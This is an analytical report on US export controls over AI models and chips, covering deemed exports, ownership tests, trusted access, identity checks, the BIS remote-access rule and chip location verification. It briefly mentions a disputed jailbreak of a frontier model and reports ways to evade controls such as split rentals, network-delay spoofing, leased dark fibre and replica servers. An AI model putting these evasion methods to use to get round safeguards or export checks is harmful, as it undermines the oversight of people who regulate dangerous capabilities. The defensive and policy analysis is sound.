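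Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks that leans towards the incremental view. It scores how far a technique takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others can obtain the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. Four members of Congress from both parties had put similar questions to Lutnick in a June 18 letter, asking whether the worrying ability was unique to this model and whether the department had held other models to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

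### What is exported when a model answers

Suppose the Canadian engineer in California sends Fable 5 a prompt, and a server in Virginia returns an answer. Although nothing has left the country, US law can still treat the exchange as an export. Its *deemed export* rule counts the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, here Canada. The rule applies only if the answer "released" technology. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control.

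Export law fits model weights best because they are the technology itself, but users who send prompts over the internet never receive them. A control on weights would therefore mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

The export might also be the content of the answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and a working attack on a power grid's software might qualify. An answer with exploit code could then be an export, unlike one with a bread recipe. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, mentioned no particular outputs and named no controlled item that the outputs would help to build. Rozenshtein allows that the government might defend a blanket ban as a precaution if Anthropic's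 filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. That argument would depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

The broadest reading, under which any use of the running model is an export, conflicts most with BIS's earlier guidance to companies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. BIS added in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology does not release it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

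The government's best reply may be that distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, lets a foreign laboratory extract some of a model's ability without holding its weights. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the translated version of a program's source code that computers run. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule leaves object code out. By this reasoning, the chance of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answer a release. The comparison is good but not decisive, since distillation at scale may be much easier than recovering source code, and BIS wrote its rule about object code with other products in mind.

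Lutnick gave two legal grounds for the order. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to a nurse in Norway. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on that ground unprecedented. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, written from a European viewpoint, suggests that covering all foreigners was probably a side effect of using export law, the only tool immediately available, rather than an attempt to cut Europe off.

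No court has settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, a company with staff in Canada who had lost access to Fable 5, sued on June 23. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that the suit ended after Anthropic restored international access. In a November 2026 rule, BIS claimed power over one kind of remote access, the renting of advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a significant departure from the bureau's earlier advice that selling computing capacity is not an export. The same rule deleted a Biden-era control on model weights that the Trump administration had not enforced, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. American export law therefore no longer lists weights, the clearest candidate for control, as a controlled item of their own, and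 the status of a model's answers remains open. At the July hearing, Kessler said the bureau still had tools to restrict how widely a developer may distribute a model, S&P Global reported.

### Ownership and control

Companies from China and other restricted countries had been getting around location rules by signing up through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed this route by excluding organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its products. This includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". Anthropic's commercial terms make its policy on supported regions part of every business contract.

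Export rules on chips use another test, based on where a company and its *ultimate parent*, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, have their headquarters. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a software firm in Singapore wants to use Claude, and China is the restricted country.

| Who owns the firm | Anthropic's 50% test | Ultimate-parent test |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated Chinese companies hold 30% each, and a Singaporean founder holds 40% | 60%: excluded | Possibly no Chinese parent: allowed |
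| One Chinese company holds 60% | 60%: excluded | Chinese parent: restricted |
| A Chinese company holds 60% of a Singapore holding company, which holds 60% of the firm | 36% if one multiplies the shares, 60% if one follows the majority at each step | Chinese parent: restricted |
| A Chinese company holds 45% and appoints most of the board | 45%: passes, though the general control test should exclude it | Depends on whether control without a majority makes a parent |

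In the first row, neither Chinese company has a majority, so the firm may count as its own ultimate parent. Anthropic's wording refers to "companies" in the plural, which most naturally means adding their shares together. This may be too strict, since it treats two rivals that happen to have invested in the same firm as if they acted together. But a single-parent test is easy to evade, because a Chinese investor can split its stake with a friendly partner.

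The result in the third row depends on how indirect ownership is calculated, which Anthropic's wording leaves open. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.6 gives 36%, which would let the firm in, even though the Chinese company can outvote all the other owners at both levels. The general control test is meant for cases like this one and the fourth, but it requires judgement, so a provider can't run it as a rule in a policy engine and get the same answer every time.

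BIS partly closes this gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the chip rule depends on headquarters and the ultimate parent, but that BIS also expects records on whether a data centre's customers have direct or indirect owners from restricted countries. The parentage of the firm in the first row would not trigger the license requirement, but a careful seller would still learn about its shareholders.

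The Singapore register might list the two Chinese companies, but the provider would also have to find out who owns the founder's 40% if he holds it through a trust, and check again whenever an owner sells. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe how it will check ownership. At the time, a lawyer who advises on AI in China told AFP that no major US AI company had imposed a formal public ban of this kind before. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* reports his view that the immediate commercial effect might be modest. An Anthropic executive estimated the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

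### Trusted access for models with strong cyber abilities

Defenders and attackers use much the same words to ask a model for flaws in server software, and a classifier reads only the words. Anthropic therefore set Fable 5's classifiers to stop clearly dangerous requests, ambiguous ones and, as a safety margin, some that are probably harmless. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers the stopped requests instead. This protects the public version but makes it less useful to professional defenders.

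*Trusted access* avoids the problem by checking the customer instead of the request. The provider vets an organisation, concludes that it has a defensive purpose, and gives it a version of the model with fewer restrictions. Project Glasswing works this way, and Anthropic has announced its extension to about 150 new organisations. A vetted hospital group can ask Mythos 5 for a working exploit against its own patient database to test a repair, a request the public model is likely to refuse.

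Vetting establishes what kind of organisation a partner is and who answers for the account, but it doesn't prove the purpose of any one request. An employee of a trusted bank could use the model against a competitor, or a thief could use the employee's password. The partner has to control its own staff, much as a business customer does under the ordinary terms, and the provider can watch for patterns that don't fit the declared work. According to Semafor's source, the White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. If so, the group got past a scheme that admitted only select companies, and nobody has said publicly how.

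Until June 2026 Anthropic chose its own partners. On June 26 the Commerce Department approved a list of partners, all of them American. Cyber defenders abroad who had used Mythos 5 through Glasswing were left out, and on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to restore their access. A flaw in a widely used operating system puts a Dutch water company at risk as much as an American one, but the Dutch company may have to wait for someone on the list to find and report it.

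OpenAI went through a similar process without a formal order. On the day of the exemption for Mythos 5, it released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. OpenAI called this a short-term step. An executive order of June 2 had already set up a voluntary framework in which developers may show a model to the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners. When Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler pointed to the bureau's tools. A developer that declines the voluntary process now knows that it may receive an "is informed" letter.

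### What identity checks cost

If Anthropic had known every user's nationality, it could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans on June 12. To know this, it would have had to collect identity documents from a very large number of people, nearly all of whom had done nothing to attract suspicion.

Anthropic already checks the identity of some users. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, it asks for a physical government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, through a contractor called Persona. Persona holds the images on its own systems, but Anthropic sets the rules for their use and can look at a record when needed, for instance to decide an appeal. The new privacy policy also covers templates of facial geometry, which some US states may class as biometric data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. A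 company spokesperson described the people affected as a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged for possible violations. The policy covers consumer accounts but not business customers, whose staff Anthropic would also have had to sort under the June order.

The dates make it doubtful that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to comply with that order, as the overview on Mondaq presumed it did. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026) dates the new policy's publication to June 8, four days before the letter, although The Next Web gives June 17 for the policy on identity verification.

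Users objected even to limited checks. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that some of the unease came from an earlier controversy over Persona's work for the chat service Discord. Stored passport and face data is worth stealing, and people can change a stolen password much more easily than their face.

The rules about documents exclude people too. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries, but refuses photocopies, digital licences and temporary paper licences. A user whose new driving licence is still in the post may have to wait, and someone without a camera can't take the selfie. These are sensible precautions against forgery, but they most affect people who have few documents, such as recent migrants.

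The number of failed checks grows with the number of users. Anthropic estimates that a check typically takes under five minutes. If a million users took five minutes each, they would spend about 83,000 hours in total. If 2% of them, an illustrative rate, still failed after several attempts, staff would have 20,000 cases to examine. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and at 100 million users the same rate would leave two million cases. No company could review that many in 90 minutes, and hurried reviewers would wrongly lock out some Americans and let some foreigners in. A check at sign-up also does not establish who is using the account a month later.

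A provider can reduce the loss of privacy by learning less about its users. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes an age check in which another contractor, Yoti, confirms that a user is an adult. Yoti deletes the selfie and documents as soon as it has checked the age and returns only a pass or a fail. A nationality check could work the same way, with the contractor looking at the passport or green card and returning only "may use this model" or "may not". Anthropic would then hold no documents that a thief could steal or a court could demand.

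This design is weak when somebody disputes the result. Once the contractor has deleted the documents, a wrongly refused user has to submit them all again, and the provider can't show a regulator why it admitted a particular person. BIS already expects chip sellers to keep records of customer checks. If it expected the same of model providers, they would have to keep at least some of the evidence that the pass-or-fail design discards.

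## Checking who rents AI computing power

BIS expects chip sellers to look into the customers of the data centres they supply, because a company can use a chip without owning it. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips appeared to be free to rent time on them in Malaysia.

### Why renting escaped the export rules

US export rules apply to goods, software and technology. A seller that ships a server with advanced chips from Texas to Shenzhen needs a license. If the server goes to Malaysia and an engineer in Shenzhen uses it remotely, the chips stay in Malaysia and only her data and results cross the border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore advised in 2009 and 2014 that such services fell outside the rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

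In October 2023 BIS barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but did not expressly say whether renting counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand then fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Smugglers probably took some of these chips on to China, so the import figures don't show how much of the trade was renting.

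### Whom the new rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it has bound companies since November 19, 2026, while BIS collects comments until January. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the sender has "knowledge" that the data centre gives restricted companies a large amount of computing power. The limit is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", where TPP (total processing performance) is the US measure of a chip's computing power.

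A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran, Cambodia and Lebanon. This test therefore restricts a Chinese firm's Paris office but not a French firm's Shanghai office. A firm jointly owned by two unrelated Chinese companies may also pass, and could then rent as many chips as it liked.

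National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip installed there has never been exported. A Chinese company can therefore rent a thousand chips in Virginia without triggering the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on applications case by case. It has also done so for some direct sales to China since January 2026, when it dropped its presumption of denial for chips such as Nvidia's H200 if the applicant meets certain conditions (BIS, 2026).

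A separate part of the rule requires a license for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, however the chips will be used. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. The limit on renting has no such exemption, so it also applies to American companies' data centres abroad.

### Counting to 12,000,000

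A chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform 989.5 trillion such steps per second on 8-bit numbers:

2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a customer crosses the 12,000,000 TPP limit with its 758th chip. With newer Nvidia chips, it takes 334 B200s or 223 B300s. The earlier AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license.

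TPP measures the size of a computer but not how long the customer uses it. A company that rents 757 H100s for a year and runs them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed can perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations while staying under the US limit throughout. That is just short of the EU AI Act's training threshold of 10²⁵.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that sites count as linked if a physical or digital network lets them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Suppose a Chinese company wants 800 H100s, which have a total TPP of 12,665,600.

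| Arrangement | TPP that counts | License |
|---|---|---|
| 800 chips at one site | 12,665,600 | Needed |
| 400 at each of two linked sites | 12,665,600 | Needed |
| 400 at each of two unlinked sites | 6,332,800 at each | Not needed under this limit |
| 400 from each of two unrelated operators with no link | 6,332,800 at each | Not needed, and neither operator sees the total |
| Two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 each at one site | 12,665,600 if the operator has to add them up | Unclear |

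Splitting the order therefore helps only if the two sites run separately. An ordinary cloud sends each job to whichever site has free machines, so its sites probably count as linked even if they are in different countries. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) likewise warns that the rule can apply to a distributed cloud. Two sites that share only a sign-in service and a billing system are harder to classify.

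Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also considers it unclear whether the operator must add up the chips of unrelated restricted customers. The limit concerns access for "companies", and the plural suggests that it applies to their combined total, so a cautious operator will assume that it does.

### Changes of use and missing answers

A Malaysian operator might buy 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, and the limit on renting wouldn't require a license for that. If it later rents 800 of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, even though they stay in the same racks under the same owner. The operator then needs a license, whether or not it had any part in the original export. National Law Review notes that sellers have to warn their buyers of this. Putting American chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the rule, because BIS has ruled out the usual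 exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. To show that it lacks knowledge, a chip seller has to obtain information on how the data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre can't or won't supply this, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

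The rule covers more than the data centre's direct customers. It also applies to computing power for an unrestricted company that trains models for a restricted one, takes part in the training, or merely provides it with models. A French laboratory that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model for a Chinese carmaker could put the Malaysian operator over the limit.

Operators that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or stop. BIS says that those who continue without a license face future export restrictions. An operator that applies immediately can still miss the deadline if BIS is slow, because a pending application doesn't satisfy it. BIS did not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though WilmerHale infers that it means the 12,000,000 limit.

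BIS exempts a data centre that gives restricted companies computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop. The seller has to report the arrangement. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things to users, and it must not generate new content. A Chinese video service could rent 5,000 chips to choose what its viewers see next, but the exemption would no longer apply if the service used them at night to write captions.

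### What an operator's control plane has to do

An operator that wants to stay under the limit needs a register of customers that records each one's headquarters, ultimate parent and owners. It also needs a count of the chips each customer can use. Its policy engine can then test every request for more chips from a restricted customer:

TPP already allocated to restricted customers + TPP requested ≤ 12,000,000

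The TPP total covers every site in a linked group. Suppose one Chinese customer has 300 H100s (4,749,600 TPP) and another has 100 B200s (3,600,000 TPP). That leaves 3,650,400 TPP under the limit, enough for 230 more H100s. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, enforces the limit, so it has to refuse a 231st H100.

If two linked sites each receive a request for 150 H100s at the same moment, each request fits under the limit but together they exceed it. The engine therefore has to reserve the chips in one shared record before it approves a request. Automatic scaling, in which a cloud adds machines as a customer's load grows, needs a fixed limit for the same reason. The operator also has to decide whether a customer who uses 100 chips but may call on 2,000 has "access" to 100 or 2,000, and counting 2,000 is safer.

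The restricted total can jump without any request. If a Chinese company buys a Singaporean customer with 600 H100s, the customer's 9,499,200 TPP raises the restricted total from 8,349,600 to 17,848,800. A check at sign-up would miss this, so the operator has to update its register and rerun the test when a customer's ownership changes. It also needs a contract that lets it reduce a customer's capacity at short notice.

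Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider separating the computing power used by restricted customers from everyone else's. An unlinked site with 700 H100s can't exceed the limit, however the scheduler assigns jobs, because it doesn't have enough chips. But the operator then can't lend idle machines to other sites. The operator should also keep the ownership papers, the allocation logs and a written account of how it counted, since a supplier may ask for evidence before the next delivery.

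### What the operator cannot see

An operator can count its chips exactly, but it often doesn't know who benefits from them. A Singaporean reseller might rent 3,000 H100s and divide them among 200 firms. If Chinese firms rent 800 of these chips, the operator is over the limit, yet its register lists all 3,000 under one customer with a Singaporean parent. In the French laboratory's case, the logs show only a French customer training a model, while the carmaker's name appears in its contract with the laboratory.

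The operator can require tenants to report their own customers, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects companies to amend contracts to require this. The tenant may then lose business because of what it reports. Confidential computing makes independent checks harder, because it is meant to stop the operator from reading what a customer runs. If a restricted customer claims the recommender exemption, the operator may have to choose between offering confidential computing and checking the claim.

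### How well the available checks work

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten ways to verify compliance that could be in place within about a year. It was written before the rule and mainly with chip exporters in mind, but four of the ten methods concern who uses chips and for what.

| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
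| Enhanced customer checks | Established | Medium | Hide the owner behind companies missing from the database |
| Audits of customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Leave a customer out of the reports |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Relatively established | Low | Set up or buy a firm with a plausible business |
| Audits of computing power provided | Novel | Medium | Spread the work over several providers |

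A "medium" rating means that a sophisticated actor can get around the check, and "low" means that a moderately resourced actor can do so alone. The ratings reflect the researchers' judgement rather than tests. The three methods rated "high" all establish where chips are. They help little in checking who rents the chips, since a rented chip is usually where its license says it should be.

In an enhanced customer check, the seller collects the buyer's registration, shareholdings, directors, intended use and facility addresses, then screens the names against US lists of restricted parties. Commercial platforms can search company records for hidden links. Avellar and Grunewald consider this a good screen before a sale but unsuitable for continuous monitoring. A cloud operator is better placed than a chip seller to repeat the search because it deals with the customer every month.

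An outside auditor can confirm that the checks took place and that the company did not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from talking about their plans. The weak point is that the company itself reports which customers are large enough to need an audit. For chip sales, BIS could find omitted customers by comparing those reports with licenses and shipping records, but renting a chip leaves no shipping record. BIS would also first have to set up a system for accrediting auditors, which does not exist yet.

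A company that rents out chips can easily compare a customer's use with its stated business. A small biology laboratory that suddenly rents thousands of chips, for example, should be asked why. The check does little against a front company that calls itself a cloud provider, because a cloud provider could plausibly need any number of chips.

An audit of computing power provided uses the operator's allocation logs, bills and usage data to work out how much each customer received:

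operations = peak speed per chip × share of peak speed used × seconds in use × number of chips

This measures something different from the November rule. A customer that uses 2,000 H100s for one week gets as many operations as one that uses 100 for twenty weeks, but only the first exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. An auditor checking compliance with the rule should therefore use the same allocation logs to find the highest number of chips in use at any moment. Avellar and Grunewald propose reports twice a year with one total per customer, which would not reveal a week-long breach.

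The paper proposes that cloud companies share information, as American banks do to detect fraud, so that they can catch customers who split their work among providers. Without this sharing, a Chinese company can rent 2,000 H100s by taking 400 from each of five unrelated operators, though it would be hard to train one large model across them. The paper also notes that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional computing power, so a limit of 758 H100s might not prevent them.

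### Whether BIS had the authority

Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) power over exports, but critics doubt that renting out computing power counts as an export. WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had pushed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new legal authority, and that the bill has not become law. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this wording as a sign that the government was divided over the rule.

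BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls. The argument is fairly strong for new shipments, since the license applies to a physical chip that leaves the United States, and BIS has long restricted exports based on their end use. It is weaker for chips that a foreign company bought lawfully years ago, because BIS has to call a new rental contract a "transfer" of a machine that nobody has moved or sold. The 90-day deadline is also a problem, because BIS did not identify which prohibition the licenses would lift.

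The second dispute is over what BIS's 2023 rule already required. BIS now maintains that the rule required a license for chips bound for a data centre where a restricted company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the computing power. This test and the new limit can give opposite results. A data centre with 100 H100s that rents 60 to a Chinese company is above the 50% threshold but far below the new limit of 12,000,000 TPP. One with 20,000 H100s that rents 1,000 to such a company is below the 50% threshold but above the new limit.

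National Law Review treats this as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments "contestable". The advice of 2009 and 2014 supports them, as does the fact that the 2023 text does not mention renting. Operators can also point to guidance of May 31, 2026, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that bona fide data centres need not stop using their chips "until further notice". This support is weaker because the guidance upheld the headquarters test, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) shows, and let operators keep using chips without declaring the original exports lawful.

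BIS wants companies that broke the 2023 rule, as BIS now interprets it, to disclose this voluntarily. An operator that disagrees with the interpretation may prefer to say nothing. But if it wants to keep a large Chinese customer after February 17, it has to apply for a license, and BIS will learn from the application about the service the operator has been running.

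## Verifying where AI chips are

The limit on renting works only if a chip sold to a data centre in Malaysia stays in Malaysia. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* puts the value at billions of dollars. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls it indisputable that AI chips are reaching unauthorised countries, though nobody knows how many chips.

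A chip's report of its own position is unreliable because the owner can feed the chip false signals. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes researchers who faked GPS signals with equipment costing about $200. GPS also works badly inside data centres because the walls block the signal. Most proposals therefore time a message to the chip and back. No message can travel faster than light, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be.

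### How a timed reply limits the distance

The measurement needs a *landmark server*, a server at a known place that times a chip's replies:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied.

Because the number is random, the owner can't prepare an answer in advance. If the round trip takes time t and light travels at speed c, the chip can be no further away than

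d = c·t/2

The formula divides by two because the message travels there and back. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 8 milliseconds. Light covers about 300,000 km per second, so the chip is at most d = 300,000 × 0.008 / 2 = 1,200 km away. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in mainland China, whatever equipment its owner has.

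The reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore, because it could also be in Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta or southern Cambodia. Southern Cambodia is about 1,000 km away, and Cambodia is also on the US list of restricted countries. To exclude it as well, the landmark would need a reply within about 6 ms, which limits the distance to 900 km. Near a border the limits become very tight. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply within 0.67 ms.

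Ordinary internet traffic is much slower than light. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, and they rarely take the shortest route. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York covers 11,050 km, although the cities are 7,500 km apart. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. At the speed of light, a reply that takes 356 ms could come from up to 53,400 km away, so it doesn't rule out any location on Earth.

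A regulator could use the speed of light in fibre instead, which would cut the limit for the 8 ms reply from 1,200 km to 800 km. A larger share of honest owners could then prove that their chips are outside a restricted country, but a smuggler with a radio or satellite link might beat the limit. Nobody can beat a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum, but IAPS expected that perhaps more than half of the measurements on honestly placed chips would be too slow to clear the chips. More landmarks close to the data centres would reduce this problem.

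### Why a slow reply proves nothing

A chip's owner can delay a message by holding it back or sending it on a detour, but can't make it travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply could equally come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Singapore with a congested connection. IAPS suggests a fixed time limit, after which the regulator assumes that the chip may be in a restricted country. This gives the owner a reason to make the reply as fast as possible.

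Some systems go further and estimate a chip's position from several landmarks, using typical internet speeds to convert delays into distances. These estimates are more precise but much easier to fool. In a 2010 experiment that IAPS cites, added delays moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. An owner can also make a chip seem closer than it is by leasing "dark fibre", a private cable without the usual congestion. IAPS estimated that such a line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Neither trick defeats the simpler check, which relies on the limit set by the speed of light.

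*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes attacks on the landmarks and the chips as well as on response times. If one quick reply is enough to clear a chip, a hacker who controls one landmark can clear any chip by reporting a false response time. If an owner extracts a chip's secret key, a small computer in Singapore can sign the replies while the chip runs in Shenzhen.

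The check also misses chips that aren't running. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip can't respond from a shipping crate or a warehouse, so the check wouldn't detect a diversion in transit. With a central register of chips, the regulator would notice any that never came online. But chips also stop responding because of faults. One US computing centre with 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips replaced about 0.45% of them a year for this reason. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose 450 a year, and a smuggler could report a missing chip as broken. To check such a claim, the regulator would have to ask for the broken chip back.

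### Recognising a chip without its key

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying a chip by its physical quirks instead of its key. They warn that an attacker with a focused ion beam or a laser microscope might read the key, and that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing system to resist advanced attacks by someone who holds the chip.

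The program makes the chip's processing units race to add one to a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which they reach it, so that order serves as the chip's fingerprint. The landmark sends a random number that changes which threads take part and how long they wait. It then compares the result with fingerprints recorded before the chip was sold. An owner can't reuse an old answer because each number produces a different fingerprint.

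Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two numbers, for 480 runs in total. They used eight of every ten runs as the register and the other two as tests. A single test run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they kept the better match from two test runs, they identified the right chip every time, although given the statistical uncertainty, the true rate could be as low as 98.5%.

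Combining the fingerprint with timing is difficult because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If an owner speeds up the chip by 1%, the calculation finishes 29 ms sooner. A signal can make a round trip to a point 4,350 km away in that time, which is more than enough to hide a move from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise this danger and the possibility that someone could simulate a chip. They have yet to show that fingerprints stay the same as chips age, travel or heat up. A much shorter program would reduce the timing problem but give less data for telling chips apart.

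*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) presents a check that a customer can run on a rented chip without the provider's help. The check measures how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the chip's memory and condenses the results into a small certificate that anyone can verify without owning a chip. The measurements barely changed on an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours. They also distinguished chip models by their internal layout. For example, the B200 joins two pieces of silicon, and reaching memory on the other piece took 30 clock cycles longer.

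This is weaker evidence of identity than Tee and Happel's. The Alpays' program told an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000, which are different products, whereas Tee and Happel distinguished 24 chips of the same model. The Alpays' location tests, however, used real networks:

| Test | Landmarks that gave usable times | Result | False sites rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host in Bulgaria, timing messages to outside landmarks | 30 | Within 3,168 km of the nearest useful landmark | 9 of 11 |
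| B200, timed by probes around the world | 168 | Within 44 km of its claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| V100, timed by probes around the world | 167 | Within 270 km of its claimed site | 11 of 11 |

The number and position of the landmarks explain most of the difference. The closest probe to the B200 got its reply in 0.79 ms. Even with a reply that fast, a probe in Gdansk could not rule out that the chip was in Kaliningrad. The false sites in the first test included Sydney and Tokyo, which are easy to rule out from Bulgaria, but the method still could not rule out Reykjavik. The tests provide little evidence about whether the method could detect a chip that had moved 100 km across a border.

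Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint stops an owner from using a proxy in the right country, because the proxy can't reproduce the chip's memory timings. But in their B200 test, the probes timed replies from an open port on the host computer, while the chip's measurements came from a separate program. The certificate links the two records but doesn't show that the chip itself produced the timed reply. Both experiments therefore leave open how a chip can prove its identity within a few milliseconds.

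### Looking at the chips

An inspector who visits a data centre doesn't have to trust a network. Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways of confirming where chips are. The last column gives weaknesses they identify.

| Check | Effectiveness | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Staged replicas |
| Timed replies to landmarks | High | Stolen control of a landmark |
| Random requests to return a chip | High | A replica, or another chip with the right serial number |
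| Fixed cameras | Medium | AI-generated video |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | AI-generated video, though unexpected instructions make this harder |
| Export documents | Low | Forged papers |

The Super Micro indictment shows how someone might deceive an inspector. Prosecutors allege that the group had shipped the real servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the identity of everyone who guides them, look for tampered labels and confirm that the equipment runs. The best check is to ask a powered-on chip for a cryptographic signature, which a replica could not produce.

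Inspections and timed replies can therefore cover each other's weaknesses. An inspector can find the small computer that is signing replies for a chip in Shenzhen, and timed replies can reveal a cabinet full of empty boxes, because empty boxes can't sign them. An inspector also needs to know what should be in the building. BIS has records of how many chips a company received over the years, but these don't show what is there today.

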